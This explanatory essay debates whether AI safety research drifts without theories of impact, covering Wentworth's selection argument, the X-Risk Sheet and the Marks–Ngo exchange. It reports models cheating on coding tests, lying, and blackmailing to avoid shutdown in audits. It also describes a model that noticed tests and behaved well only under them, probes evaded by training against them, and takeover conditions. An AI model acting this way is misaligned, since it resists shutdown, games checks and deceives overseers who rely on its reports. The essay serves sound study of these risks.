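# Does AI safety research drift without impact scrutiny? Capabilities, prestige and the case for theories of impact

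## What research drift and theories of impact are

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep present and future AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the field grew out of worry about catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or harm of similar scale. Its best-known branch, alignment research, tries to make an AI system's goals and conduct match what people want. Safety researchers today do very different things, from mapping the insides of neural networks to training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and they disagree about how much explaining each project needs. The questions here are whether safety researchers must be able to say how their work reduces catastrophic risk, and what happens to the field if nobody has to.

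People who would demand an answer fear drift, which happens when a research field moves away from its declared purpose without a decision to change it. Researchers accused of drift mostly reject the charge. They disagree partly because they do not all share one purpose, so work that looks like drift to one group may be central to another's aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts of alignment and argues that a realistic piece of work can serve one while setting back another, partly because researchers have different threats in mind.

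Critics say the field drifts toward capabilities, prestige, or irrelevance. Capabilities are what an AI system can do in general, as opposed to how safely it does it. Work on truthfulness can drift toward capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that "more truthful" can mean more honest, better calibrated (the model's confidence matches how often it is right), or simply more accurate. A team that tries to make a model more honest but only raises its score on factual questions has done ordinary machine learning.

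Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at the AI company DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he moved. This is one man's account of his motives, and a researcher with mixed motives can still do good work, but a field will drift if many people in it make choices for those reasons.

The standard picture of drift into irrelevance comes from Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, who imagines two newcomers. Alice works on getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, finds after some months that she is making no progress, and leaves the problem. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets toy results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps receiving grants. Wentworth thinks Bob's results don't help solve the problems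 that matter. He calls this the streetlight effect, meaning that people choose a problem because it is easy to study, not because the answer is likely to lie there. Both characters are invented, and Wentworth assumes that most of the field is in Bob's position. One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for tractable problems.

A deliberate change of aim differs from research drift. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported poor results from a favoured tool, the sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into separately readable features), and said in the report's title that it was giving the tool lower priority. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the report among the company's outputs. A talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*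 then made the new direction public. According to the *Shallow Review* website, the reasoning is to apply simple tools to concrete safety problems, check them on proxy tasks (measurable tasks that stand in for the problem one cares about), and get working monitors sooner. The team gave a reason for the change and named a new aim that outsiders can check. The pivot may still be a mistake, and Wentworth's sympathisers could call it another case of choosing easier problems over more important ones, but people can argue with the decision and reverse it.

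### Writing out a theory of impact

A theory of impact is an explicit, step-by-step explanation of how a piece of research is expected to reduce catastrophic risk, including the assumptions each step needs. Some researchers call this a "theory of change". Impact scrutiny means asking for this explanation and checking it before or during the work.

A team might want to build a lie detector for language models. It would train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model itself represents as false. The chain might run as follows.

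1. The probe catches deliberate falsehoods in today's models. *Assumption:* the team's training examples are real deceptions, and not fiction or honest error.
2. The same method works on much stronger models. *Assumption:* those models still represent truth and falsehood in a form that a simple probe can read.
3. AI companies run the probe on their products and act on its alarms. *Assumption:* false alarms are rare enough, and the cost low enough, for a company under commercial pressure to leave it switched on.
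4. Acting on an alarm averts a catastrophe. *Assumption:* some catastrophe would begin with a deception that the probe can see and that no other safeguard would have caught.
5. The project does not create more risk than it removes. *Assumption:* nobody uses the probe in a way that makes models more dangerous.

This project is most likely to prove irrelevant through a failure at the second link, because the probe works on today's models but not on stronger ones. The papers would be sound, but the danger would be unchanged. The same would be true if a company never switched the probe on. The project could do harm at the fifth link. If a company trains its model against the probe, penalising every alarm, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect. The company would then have a dangerous system and a probe reading that suggests it is safe. In both cases the first link holds,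 and that is the link a conference reviewer would examine.

Writing the chain down also lets the team estimate how likely it is to hold. If the team gives each of the first four assumptions a 70% chance and treats them as independent, the whole chain holds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The project would still be well worth doing for a one-in-four chance of averting a catastrophe. The team can also use the chain to decide what to test. For example, it could train the probe on a small model and try it on a larger one this month. A failure would be very informative, though a success would prove little about future systems.

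Hendrycks and Mazeika drew up a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, and filled it in for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes an image classifier more robust by training it on the worst small alterations an attacker could make to each picture. Their theory of impact starts from the idea that a powerful AI pursuing a flawed objective will look for the flaws, much as an attacker looks for images a classifier gets wrong. If so, techniques that make classifiers more robust may one day make objectives harder to exploit. The weak link, they note, is that the mathematical distance used to define a "small" change to a picture may have no bearing on objectives, and somebody would have to find one that does.

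Other chains consist almost entirely of assumptions. Arb Research tried to state the theory behind what it calls iterative alignment, the everyday practice of adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. It estimates that more than 500 people work on this full time. The resulting theory assumes, among many other things, that progress will be "generally smooth", that a model cannot easily deceive without practice, and that alignment is "a superficial feature" of a model. The reviewers reconstructed this theory as outsiders and spent about two hours on each entry, so the teams doing the work might describe it more favourably.

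### Differential progress, externalities and counterfactuals

The fifth link in the lie-detector chain involves what Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capability externality, a gain in AI capability that safety research often produces as a by-product. In their example, a researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety measure. She can produce model B, which improves only on safety, or model C, which improves on both safety and general ability. Both score better on safety than A, but C's effect on overall safety is unclear because a more capable system can do more good and more damage.

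Research makes differential progress when it advances safety more than it advances capabilities. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this a condition of funding, saying he hoped to support work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general" (Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*). *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a research programme that grew out of academic machine learning, sets a stricter standard by making minimal externalities one of its three pillars.

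A project's effects can be measured in months of the field's ordinary progress. If a project advances safety by six months and capabilities by two, its externality is two months and its differential progress is four months in safety's favour, so it looks good so far.

Counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work, can reverse that verdict. Suppose another safety team was about to publish results worth five of those six months, and nobody else was close to the capability gain. The project then added one month of safety and two of capabilities, a net loss of one month. Suppose instead that a product team was about to find the capability gain, and nobody else was working on the safety side. The project then added six months of safety and no capabilities. The two cases differ only in the guess about what other people would have done.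 Nobody has figures like these for a real project, so in practice the verdict depends mostly on that guess.

A group that included Hendrycks and Mazeika built Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with moral labels on the player's possible actions, to test whether AI agents behave decently. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the group modified a widely used software library to generate text faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika list this as a capability externality but add that it mattered little because other tools already gave similar speedups. This kind of argument is much harder to accept as a justification for a career. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* discusses safety-minded researchers who build more capable AI on the theory that someone less careful would otherwise fill the post. It calls the theory badly mistaken because few people push the frontier forward and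 they are not interchangeable.

### RLHF, interpretability and benchmarks

Most disputes about drift concern a handful of techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people prefer. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then adjust the first model to score well with the second. RLHF is attractive for safety because nobody can write "be helpful and do not deceive" as a formula, but people can often recognise the behaviour when they see it. Training toward preferences is also commercially useful. Users prefer smarter models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika observe, so this training can make a model more capable in general. Researchers still dispute whether work on RLHF hastened ChatGPT. But when people cannot tell a good answer from a plausible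 one, their preferences stop being a reliable guide, so researchers look for scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided.

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Some of it tries to reverse-engineer the full computation, and some only reads off or alters one property at a time. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes an example of the second kind. Anthropic, an AI company, tested one of its Sonnet models for misaligned behaviour and got a perfect result, which turned out to mean that the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt announcing a test and on one announcing a real user, then subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activity. This seemed to remove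 its awareness of the test, so the company could measure its behaviour again. Interpretability also has the longest record of stated theories of impact. The researcher Neel Nanda published a list of twenty, and *How interpretability can be impactful* examined the mechanism and scale of many of them. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* rejected most of them, arguing that whatever people want from interpretability is probably easier to get without it.

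A benchmark, such as Jiminy Cricket, is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets researchers compare models or methods. Good benchmarks make a vague goal concrete and attract many researchers, but a benchmark can misdirect them if its score tracks something other than the safety property it stands for. Anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data, is a mild example. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image classifiers' detection scores against their accuracy and found that the two rise together, so a team could raise its safety score just by building a better classifier. They also found methods that improved detection without raising accuracy much.

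### From alignment theory to company safety teams

The demand for a theory of impact arose later than the field itself. Early alignment work was largely theoretical, and much of it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied idealised reasoning agents. According to Ngo, its head Nate Soares described the research in 2015 as a search for what would remain unsolvable even if the problem were far easier. In a 2018 essay, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, warned readers against linking the institute's research directly to its uses. Ngo says the rule of advancing alignment faster than capabilities was at first a background consideration, and became important only when the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to justify projects by their expected consequences, became influential in the field.

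Around 2016 the field turned toward machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) framed accident risk as five practical research problems, including how to keep a system from causing unwanted side effects and from gaming its reward. MIRI published its own machine-learning agenda that year (Taylor et al., 2016), which set out eight research areas. The agenda's condition for a solution resembles a link in a theory of impact, because the solution must work on systems far more capable than those of the time and must not depend on the system never discovering some discoverable fact.

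Christiano made the case for the turn. He advocated what became known as prosaic alignment, which is research on aligning AI built with present methods and without new insight into the nature of intelligence. Some people thought this work was premature because nobody knew what powerful AI would look like. He answered that it might look like existing systems, in which case researchers could start immediately. Others, several of them at MIRI, thought that aligning such systems was probably impossible. He replied that confident claims of impossibility are very hard to get right, and that a convincing proof would be valuable too, because it would show that the world had to rely on coordination between AI developers.

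After his doctorate in 2017, Christiano took this programme to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). By about 2018 he and others had proposed several schemes for scalable oversight, including debate, while much of their engineering effort went into RLHF, first on simple agents in toy environments and then on language models. At DeepMind, co-founder Shane Legg had set up a technical safety team by 2018, and researchers there later used RLHF to build a chatbot called Sparrow. Former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and its first paper presented a general-purpose language assistant as a testbed for alignment research. Ngo, who saw much of this from the inside, now argues that the justifications people gave for such work made the drift worse.

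By 2025 there were many more safety teams. Arb Research names thirteen at Anthropic alone, including one on interpretability, one on the model's character and one on model welfare. Its review puts safety staff at under 5% of employees at each of five large developers, and under 1% at the lowest. It describes safety at Meta, one of the five, as "integrated into" capabilities research.

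## The case for demanding theories of impact

People who want researchers to state a theory of impact worry about selection effects, which can turn a field away from its most important problems even if every researcher in it is honest and competent. John Wentworth illustrates this in his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, in which Alice gives up on a hard problem and Bob keeps getting toy results on an easier one. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can't easily see whether it affects humanity's survival, so they fund the progress they can see. Wentworth describes how research ideas compete for followers, and how easy problems win because they give people something to show.

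Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside AI companies. In another invented story, the head of a company wants to win the race to general AI and also needs a safety strategy, perhaps for political cover and perhaps out of real concern. He consults two prominent safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views can be read as leaving some room for racing. The company adopts the more permissive view, and the version that reaches its staff is friendlier to racing than the original. Wentworth gives these characters the first names of Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, he says "for no particular reason", but offers no evidence about how OpenAI chose its approach.

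Wentworth's last mechanism is psychological. Carol, a newcomer, works on the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so a disaster might look like a success. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She may later justify this by saying that the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that it will help align near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often, he says, she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

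Carol's justifications are short theories of impact, which is a problem for anyone who cites this essay in favour of impact scrutiny. Wentworth expects that if you argue her out of one, she will find another. He would rather recruit different people, with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. Those who want theories of impact share his diagnosis, but they have to believe that stating and checking the steps in such a theory will change what researchers do, which he doubts.

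### The selection argument in numbers

A toy model with invented numbers helps show what the selection argument requires. Suppose a field has 100 projects, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. In each round, 20% of the hard projects and 60% of the easy projects succeed visibly. The next 100 projects are then split between hard and easy problems in the same proportion as the successes, so the second round has 25 hard projects and 75 easy ones.

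| Round | Hard projects | Easy projects | Hard successes | Easy successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 2 | 54 |
| 4 | about 4 | about 96 | about 1 | about 58 |

The share of projects on hard problems falls from 50% to about 4% in three rounds, though nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter. Hard projects succeed 20% of the time and easy ones 60%, so the ratio of hard to easy projects shrinks by a factor of three each round, from 1:1 to 1:3, 1:9 and 1:27. Success rates of 2% and 6% would give the same decline. Starting with 90% of projects on hard problems would only delay it by two rounds.

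The result depends mostly on the assumption that new projects copy only visible successes. If a funder reserved a fifth of each round's projects for hard problems, whatever their results, and the rest kept copying successes, the hard share would settle at 30%. If everyone counted a success on a hard problem as worth three on an easy one, the share would stay at 50%. Counting it as worth two would only slow the decline, to about 23% after three steps. Advocates of impact scrutiny want to add this kind of weight. The decline would also stop if the field ran short of easy problems and the success rate on them fell to 20%.

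The share of hard projects can also fall sharply while their number grows. If the field tripled in size each round, the number of hard projects would rise from 50 to about 96 after three rounds, but their share would fall to only 4% of the total. This matters for AI safety because the field has expanded so quickly. The falling share might not bother someone who believes a few dozen good projects are enough, but it should be a serious concern for anyone who believes newcomers learn what counts as good work from the people around them.

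Finally, the model leaves open whether the hard problems are the right ones. Wentworth concedes this, saying it is "totally possible" that the easy things are the right things to focus on. In earlier essays, to which he refers readers who disagree, he argues that they aren't.

### Objections to Wentworth

Leo Gao, commenting on the essay, agreed that most prosaic alignment work is streetlighting but accused Wentworth of a nirvana fallacy, judging a real field against an ideal one. Gao compared alignment with capabilities research, where older language and vision researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers with no grasp of meaning. They had a point about the shallowness, but the networks were still a large step forward. Gao also guessed that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference are useless for building general AI, yet capabilities have advanced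 alarmingly fast. Bad work and bad incentives in a field don't show that it contains no good work.

Wentworth replied that he did not object to the 90%, but that the most popular work in alignment is bad. He proposed judging a result by whether it will still be relevant after people have solved the rest of the problem in ways nobody can now predict. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in capabilities too. He said the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which related a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, went almost unnoticed when it appeared. If that is right, the wrong work can be popular for years without ruining a field, which is a serious problem for the selection argument.

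The two came closest to agreeing on interpretability. Wentworth said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times more time than it seems to have. The essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* is much harsher. Wentworth called four other lines of work that Gao listed, including scalable oversight, basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. He didn't argue this in detail there, and other commenters asked him to. One complained that critics of prosaic work repeat the same general objection without engaging with particular papers, even though researchers are often willing to change direction when shown how their own project could fail.

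Another commenter said that about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem. He argued that if Wentworth were right, Wentworth should be able to talk them out of it, and he was fairly sure that Wentworth couldn't. Wentworth said that in his experience people defend their work as valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution, rather than claiming it will solve alignment. But fitting into a larger solution is hard when nobody knows the other parts, and he thinks these researchers haven't tried to do it. This seems to me the best argument in the exchange for writing out a theory of impact, because researchers can fail to work out how their part would fit without noticing that they have skipped that step.

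Another commenter, sympathetic to Wentworth, thought that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by streetlighting, as other young sciences have, but far too slowly. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much time is left. Gao's picture of a wasteful field that still solves the problems eventually is reassuring if there are decades to spare, but much less so if superintelligence is a few years away.

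Wentworth's idea of "hard problems" was also criticized. Theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are. Christiano once published a 27-point list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. A commenter who mentioned the list guessed that stubborn work on a doomed or irrelevant problem had done as much harm as streetlighting. People reviewing theories of impact would face the same disagreement, since a reviewer trained by Yudkowsky would reject different projects than one trained by Christiano.

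Wentworth's account of recruitment fared worst. He blames student clubs linked to effective altruism for supplying newcomers who lack the skill to see a way into hard problems. A commenter from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent scholars were undergraduates. One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* called the essay harmful on balance and put most of it down to a difference in taste. Another praised it but disliked the assumption that everyone should work backwards from the big problem, because researchers with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity. The recruitment error weakens Wentworth's remedy more than his selection argument, which works the same way whoever the newcomers are.

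### The questions an author would answer

Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet has fifteen questions for researchers to answer about a safety paper, some in writing and others by ticking a box. A tick is usually a warning sign, but no single answer determines whether a paper is worthwhile.

Eight questions are about long-term impact. The author explains how the work should reduce existential risk, ideally with the likely objections and what would change the author's mind. The author then lists the dangers that the work affects directly, the background factors that it affects indirectly, and a future scenario in which it prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life. The other four are boxes, which the author ticks in these cases:

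- The result is fragile, for example because nobody has demonstrated it on leading models.
- No practical system could plausibly do the task much better than people, so a future human-level AI might make the work obsolete.
- The method depends heavily on human reliability.
- The method costs a lot in capability or money, so companies under competitive pressure may not use it unless regulators require it.

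Six more questions are about capabilities. The author explains how the work improves safety more than general ability, and names a way it could speed up capabilities or cause a catastrophe. The boxes cover whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study, whether it serves general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, whether general cognitive ability or education predicts the skill in people, and whether the safety gain comes from a capability gain. In the last question, the author can note anything uncertain.

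The sheet covers capabilities because a capability externality can leave a paper's effect on overall safety unclear, as with model C. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that safety research should improve safety beyond what would have happened by default, and that capabilities research already has plenty of people. They recommend that researchers test each method on both the safety measure and a stand-in for general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition dataset) or scores in Atari games.

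Two answers in their sheet for adversarial training point in opposite directions. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive, so it plainly isn't a capability gain in disguise. But these drawbacks count against it on competitive pressure, and the sheet concedes that they are why most real-world image classifiers don't use it. A project can therefore have almost no capability externality because it is unattractive, and almost no impact for the same reason, which an author who wrote only about externalities would miss.

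The answers to the question about how the work could do harm include some admissions that an ordinary paper would leave out. One is that reliable detection of trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network, could lead armies to trust AI more and put it in weapons. Another, for a paper on anomaly detection, is that repressive governments could use the technique to entrench themselves. But Hendrycks and Mazeika, who co-wrote at least two of the five example papers, chose all five because they reduce risk, so the examples don't show whether the sheet would stop a bad project.

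Asking about indirect effects is reasonable, but it also makes the demand for a theory of impact much easier to satisfy. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it simplistic to require that all work reduce risk directly. Accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, and safety engineers have learned to care about background conditions such as an organisation's safety culture, the cost of safety features and pressure to ship. For example, the adversarial training sheet lists a benefit to safety culture because the paper created a metric, and almost anyone who builds a safety benchmark could claim the same.

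Hendrycks and Mazeika would also disagree with Wentworth about which projects to favour. Like many funders, they rank problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and they regard a problem as more tractable if it has measurable benchmarks on which researchers are making progress. Bob's work on debate would score well on tractability, and Alice's work would score badly. Both sides want researchers to aim at catastrophic risk, but Wentworth thinks the measurable progress that Hendrycks and Mazeika count in a problem's favour lures researchers to the wrong problems.

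### Sequent and the neglected lines of work

In June 2026 a group of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an organisation that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, announced a nonprofit called Sequent. Its founding team includes Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. One heading in their announcement is "Alignment is not on track". Under it they write, more cautiously, that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready when superintelligence arrives, which could be within a few years. Clark used the bolder wording in his headline for *Import AI 461*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

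Sequent's founders complain that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear, using methods that work but that could stop working at a point nobody can predict. They want principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training and testing will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world, where people cannot easily control the situation. In debate, for example, a theorist may be able to prove that the AI systems are safe if they play the game as well as possible, but that proof is useless if practical training never gets them to play that way. To fill this gap in the theory of impact, the founders want to hire people who study how networks learn and have them work with people who study debate.

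They also describe a pull much like the one in Wentworth's essay. They believe that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely empirical, and that a researcher who joined a company to try something different would struggle to resist the more urgent work on present systems. They expect the same pull inside Sequent. They also want to stay independent because they may find only obstacles, in which case "we might need to yell". Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose approach they criticise, agrees that independence would help them raise the alarm.

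Sequent's founding is decent evidence that some experienced people see a gap. Irving helped establish RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, so he knows the companies' methods first-hand. But the founders were also trying to raise $100–150 million, which gave them an incentive to describe a gap. The founding is much weaker evidence that the neglected work would succeed. The founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to work, say that all their bets could fail, and are not confident that the automated research they rely on heavily will arrive in time. Nor does the founding show that a lack of impact scrutiny caused the neglect, since a shortage of time, commercial pressure or an honest belief in empirical methods would have the same effect. If the money arrives, Sequent will itself counteract selection, much like the reserved fifth in the toy model.

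### What the position predicts

If the selection argument is right, the share of safety work aimed at catastrophic risk should fall as the field grows, except where somebody deliberately protects it, even if researchers' stated beliefs about the risk stay the same. Popular safety benchmarks should often reward general capability, since teams can raise their scores on such benchmarks by doing ordinary machine learning. Researchers who leave hard problems should mostly leave because they ran out of results, money or job prospects, and seldom because somebody showed them that the problem was unimportant. A steady share of work on catastrophic risk without special protection, or popular benchmarks that mostly measure something separate from capability, would count against the argument.

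A falling share would not prove drift, because a field that sensibly prefers tractable problems would show one too. The better test is whether the methods behind the easy results on today's models keep working on much stronger ones. If they do, Gao's comparison with neural networks looks right, and the field was making progress all along. If researchers have to start again with each generation of models, Wentworth's comparison looks right.

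Even if drift is real, scrutiny might not prevent it. The case for demanding theories of impact also depends on whether someone who applied these questions to past projects, using only what people knew at the time, could pick out the ones that later disappointed or did harm. If researchers can write an equally convincing answer for whatever they already wanted to do, as Carol can, the questions will not change what they work on.

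## The case that safety and capability work cannot be separated

The accusation that a field is drifting toward capabilities assumes that critics can tell capability work from safety work. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, doubts that the two can be cleanly separated and thinks that researchers who try to separate them do worse science. He argued this in a reply to Richard Ngo's post *What just happened?*, which blames alignment researchers for pushing AI forward in the name of safety. Marks wrote that he was probably a central example of the people Ngo wanted to persuade to leave their jobs.

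### A blurred line

Marks says that studying alignment seriously leads to questions about capabilities, and vice versa. For example, a team that wants to know whether a model is hiding something must first find out what the model knows. Marks thinks many safety researchers avoid questions that seem to be purely about capabilities, which leaves gaps in the science. Others study these questions but keep the work secret, so nobody else can check it or build on it.

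Ngo had criticised Paul Christiano for working on RLHF when Christiano's theory was about more ambitious schemes for scalable oversight, but Marks thinks RLHF was the right place to start. Suppose a team trains a model using debate, and its answers become more truthful. Debate also relies on human judgments, so the improvement might come entirely from those judgments. To find out, the team has to run plain RLHF with the same judgments and compare the results. A safety team therefore needs a good version of RLHF, even if RLHF also makes a better product. This is a strong argument for running the comparison, but a much weaker one for building RLHF into a commercial chatbot, which the comparison doesn't require.

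Marks also doubts that people can recognise deep progress by argument alone. He would rather see whether an insight helps with a practical task, because that separates real insights from illusory ones. He points out that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy, although Ngo often praises it. Ngo answered that he mostly praises the early work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, and that he doesn't want to restrict anyone's questions. He wants researchers to spend less time asking whether a method works and more time trying to explain things that surprise them, as Darwin did with birds and beetles.

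Marks and Ngo agree about the blurred line more than their tone suggests. Ngo also concludes that the distinction between alignment and capabilities has lost most of its meaning. Marks infers that researchers should worry less about which side their work falls on, while Ngo infers that nobody should trust work because it is labeled alignment. Both conclusions are awkward for the X-Risk Sheet, where authors are supposed to show that their work improves safety more than general ability. But there can still be clear cases on either side of a blurred line. Even without a perfect definition of capabilities, we can see that the anomaly-detection methods Hendrycks and Mazeika picked out differ from simply training a bigger classifier.

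### Safety progress from ordinary machine learning

If safety and capability work overlap, researchers who never think about catastrophe should produce some safety progress by accident. Some effective altruists argued years ago that these researchers produce a lot of it. Few researchers worked on safety because of catastrophic risk, even compared with a single academic subfield. But ordinary machine learning overlaps with near-term safety, which overlaps with long-term safety, so a large academic field might contribute more than a small dedicated one.

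Commercial pressure also pushes companies to do safety work. A company that sells AI tools to hospitals needs them to detect when a scan shows the wrong body part, so it has to work on anomaly detection whether or not anyone there worries about AI. A cleaning robot whose only goal is to remove dust might throw out dusty valuables or rip open a couch cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would buy that robot, so its makers would have to solve a small alignment problem before they could sell it.

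The main objection is that alignment needs focused attention, and people who are trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems. The disagreement is over how much to discount their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers work directly on alignment and 2,000 academics work on neighbouring topics. If each academic's work is worth 20% of a dedicated researcher's, the academics count as 400 people and supply 80% of the progress. One critic of the argument guessed that the dedicated group had done about 70% of the valuable work. For that to be true here, the 2,000 academics would have to count as only about 43 people, a discount of about 98%. Another commenter said the right discount could be anywhere from 10% to 98%, so comparing headcounts does little to resolve the disagreement.

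The answer also varies by problem. Academic work on one oversight method can make up for neglect of another that does the same job, but not for neglect of a problem that every solution depends on solving and that won't show up in products until models are much stronger.

### Commercial gains and today's models

Marks says he follows much the same policy as Christiano and would have made the same choices in his place. He agrees that if those choices made the world worse, he should change what he works on. But he doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did, because Ngo counts the ways alignment work made AI more valuable and assumes the benefits were close to nothing.

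Marks thinks the commercial gains were basically inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and progress on deep problems would probably fix some shallow ones too. So we'd expect alignment research to have made AI more saleable whether the research was good or bad for the world. He adds that developers still compete mainly on intelligence and secondarily on alignment.

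This argument is a problem for Marks. If companies need certain work to sell their products, they would probably have done it anyway, so its counterfactual impact on safety is small. A commenter on Ngo's post made this point, arguing that companies take a problem seriously once it becomes obvious, as with July's attack on Hugging Face, and that solving the obvious problems early leaves no more time for the obscure ones. A reply distinguished problems obvious enough for a company to fix from problems obvious enough for the world to stop and wait, which is a much higher bar. Marks says that production work on alignment can often go to researchers who aren't mainly motivated by safety, but he would still want safety researchers to do some of it, partly to learn how real systems behave.

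Marks also asks Ngo to consider how much worse things could be. Today's models could cause a great deal of havoc and mostly don't. Many produce a rough account of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks that no program can score, such as investigating why another model misbehaved. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of it to luck. Marks accepts that there has been plenty.

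The best evidence that deliberate alignment work helped comes from *Alignment is not solved* (2026) by Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Leike recalls being nervous in early 2025, when models that had gone through heavy reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and lied. His team measures such behavior with automated audits, in which one AI model invents scenarios that might lead another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. To stop models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, the team added some training examples and adjusted the reinforcement learning, and the measured rate of such behavior fell to roughly zero.

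A model that recognises an audit can behave well only while it is being audited, as Anthropic found with one of its Sonnet models. Leike says the team removed a dataset that made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the model then became less suspicious and less misaligned. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one model and was reported by the company that sells it.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December because he thought current methods would be enough.

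Leike doesn't go that far. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, and made little progress. Transformer also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, who expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Leike argues that people don't have to align such a model themselves. They only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have good reason to trust, and it can do the rest.

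### The successive-generations plan

Marks set out the conditions for this plan to work. He imagines developers building AI systems in generations, AI-1, AI-2 and so on. For every generation N, two things must be true:

1. AI-N does not succeed in taking over.
2. AI-N is useful enough to help make both conditions true of AI-(N+1). It must not sabotage that work, and it must be good enough at it.

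The second condition refers to itself, so a single failure can break the chain. The reasons the first condition holds will also change. AI systems can't take over today because they aren't capable enough. Later, safety may depend on how secure computer systems are against attack, what safeguards surround each model, and whether the model has any interest in taking over.

Marks cares about small improvements because they compound across model generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of meeting the conditions, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that ten generations all meet them is about 60%. Raising each step to 97% raises the total to about 74%, and 99% gives about 90%. A method that makes the next model slightly less likely to sabotage safety research therefore matters a lot if people can repeat the gain at every step. Under this plan, much of what Wentworth would call streetlighting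 is the right work to do.

Ngo objected that nobody has a reliable way to tell how close an AI is to taking over. The first condition looks the same ten generations before a takeover as one generation before, so a company can believe its plan is working until it fails. He suggested a stricter test, that an AI should not gain more power for itself than people gain by using it. He compared the people in charge to a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only because the Indians were divided, and said that copies of one AI model might find it much easier to unite. Marks next replied to a different part of Ngo's argument, and the two agreed to talk in person.

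Ngo also guessed that AI may already have subverted part of Anthropic's computing infrastructure without the company knowing, but he gave no direct evidence. His stricter test is hard to apply, and he admits that control is difficult to define. But even if he is wrong on both points, the missing signal is a serious problem for the plan, because the arithmetic above is useless if nobody can tell a 95% step from a 60% one.

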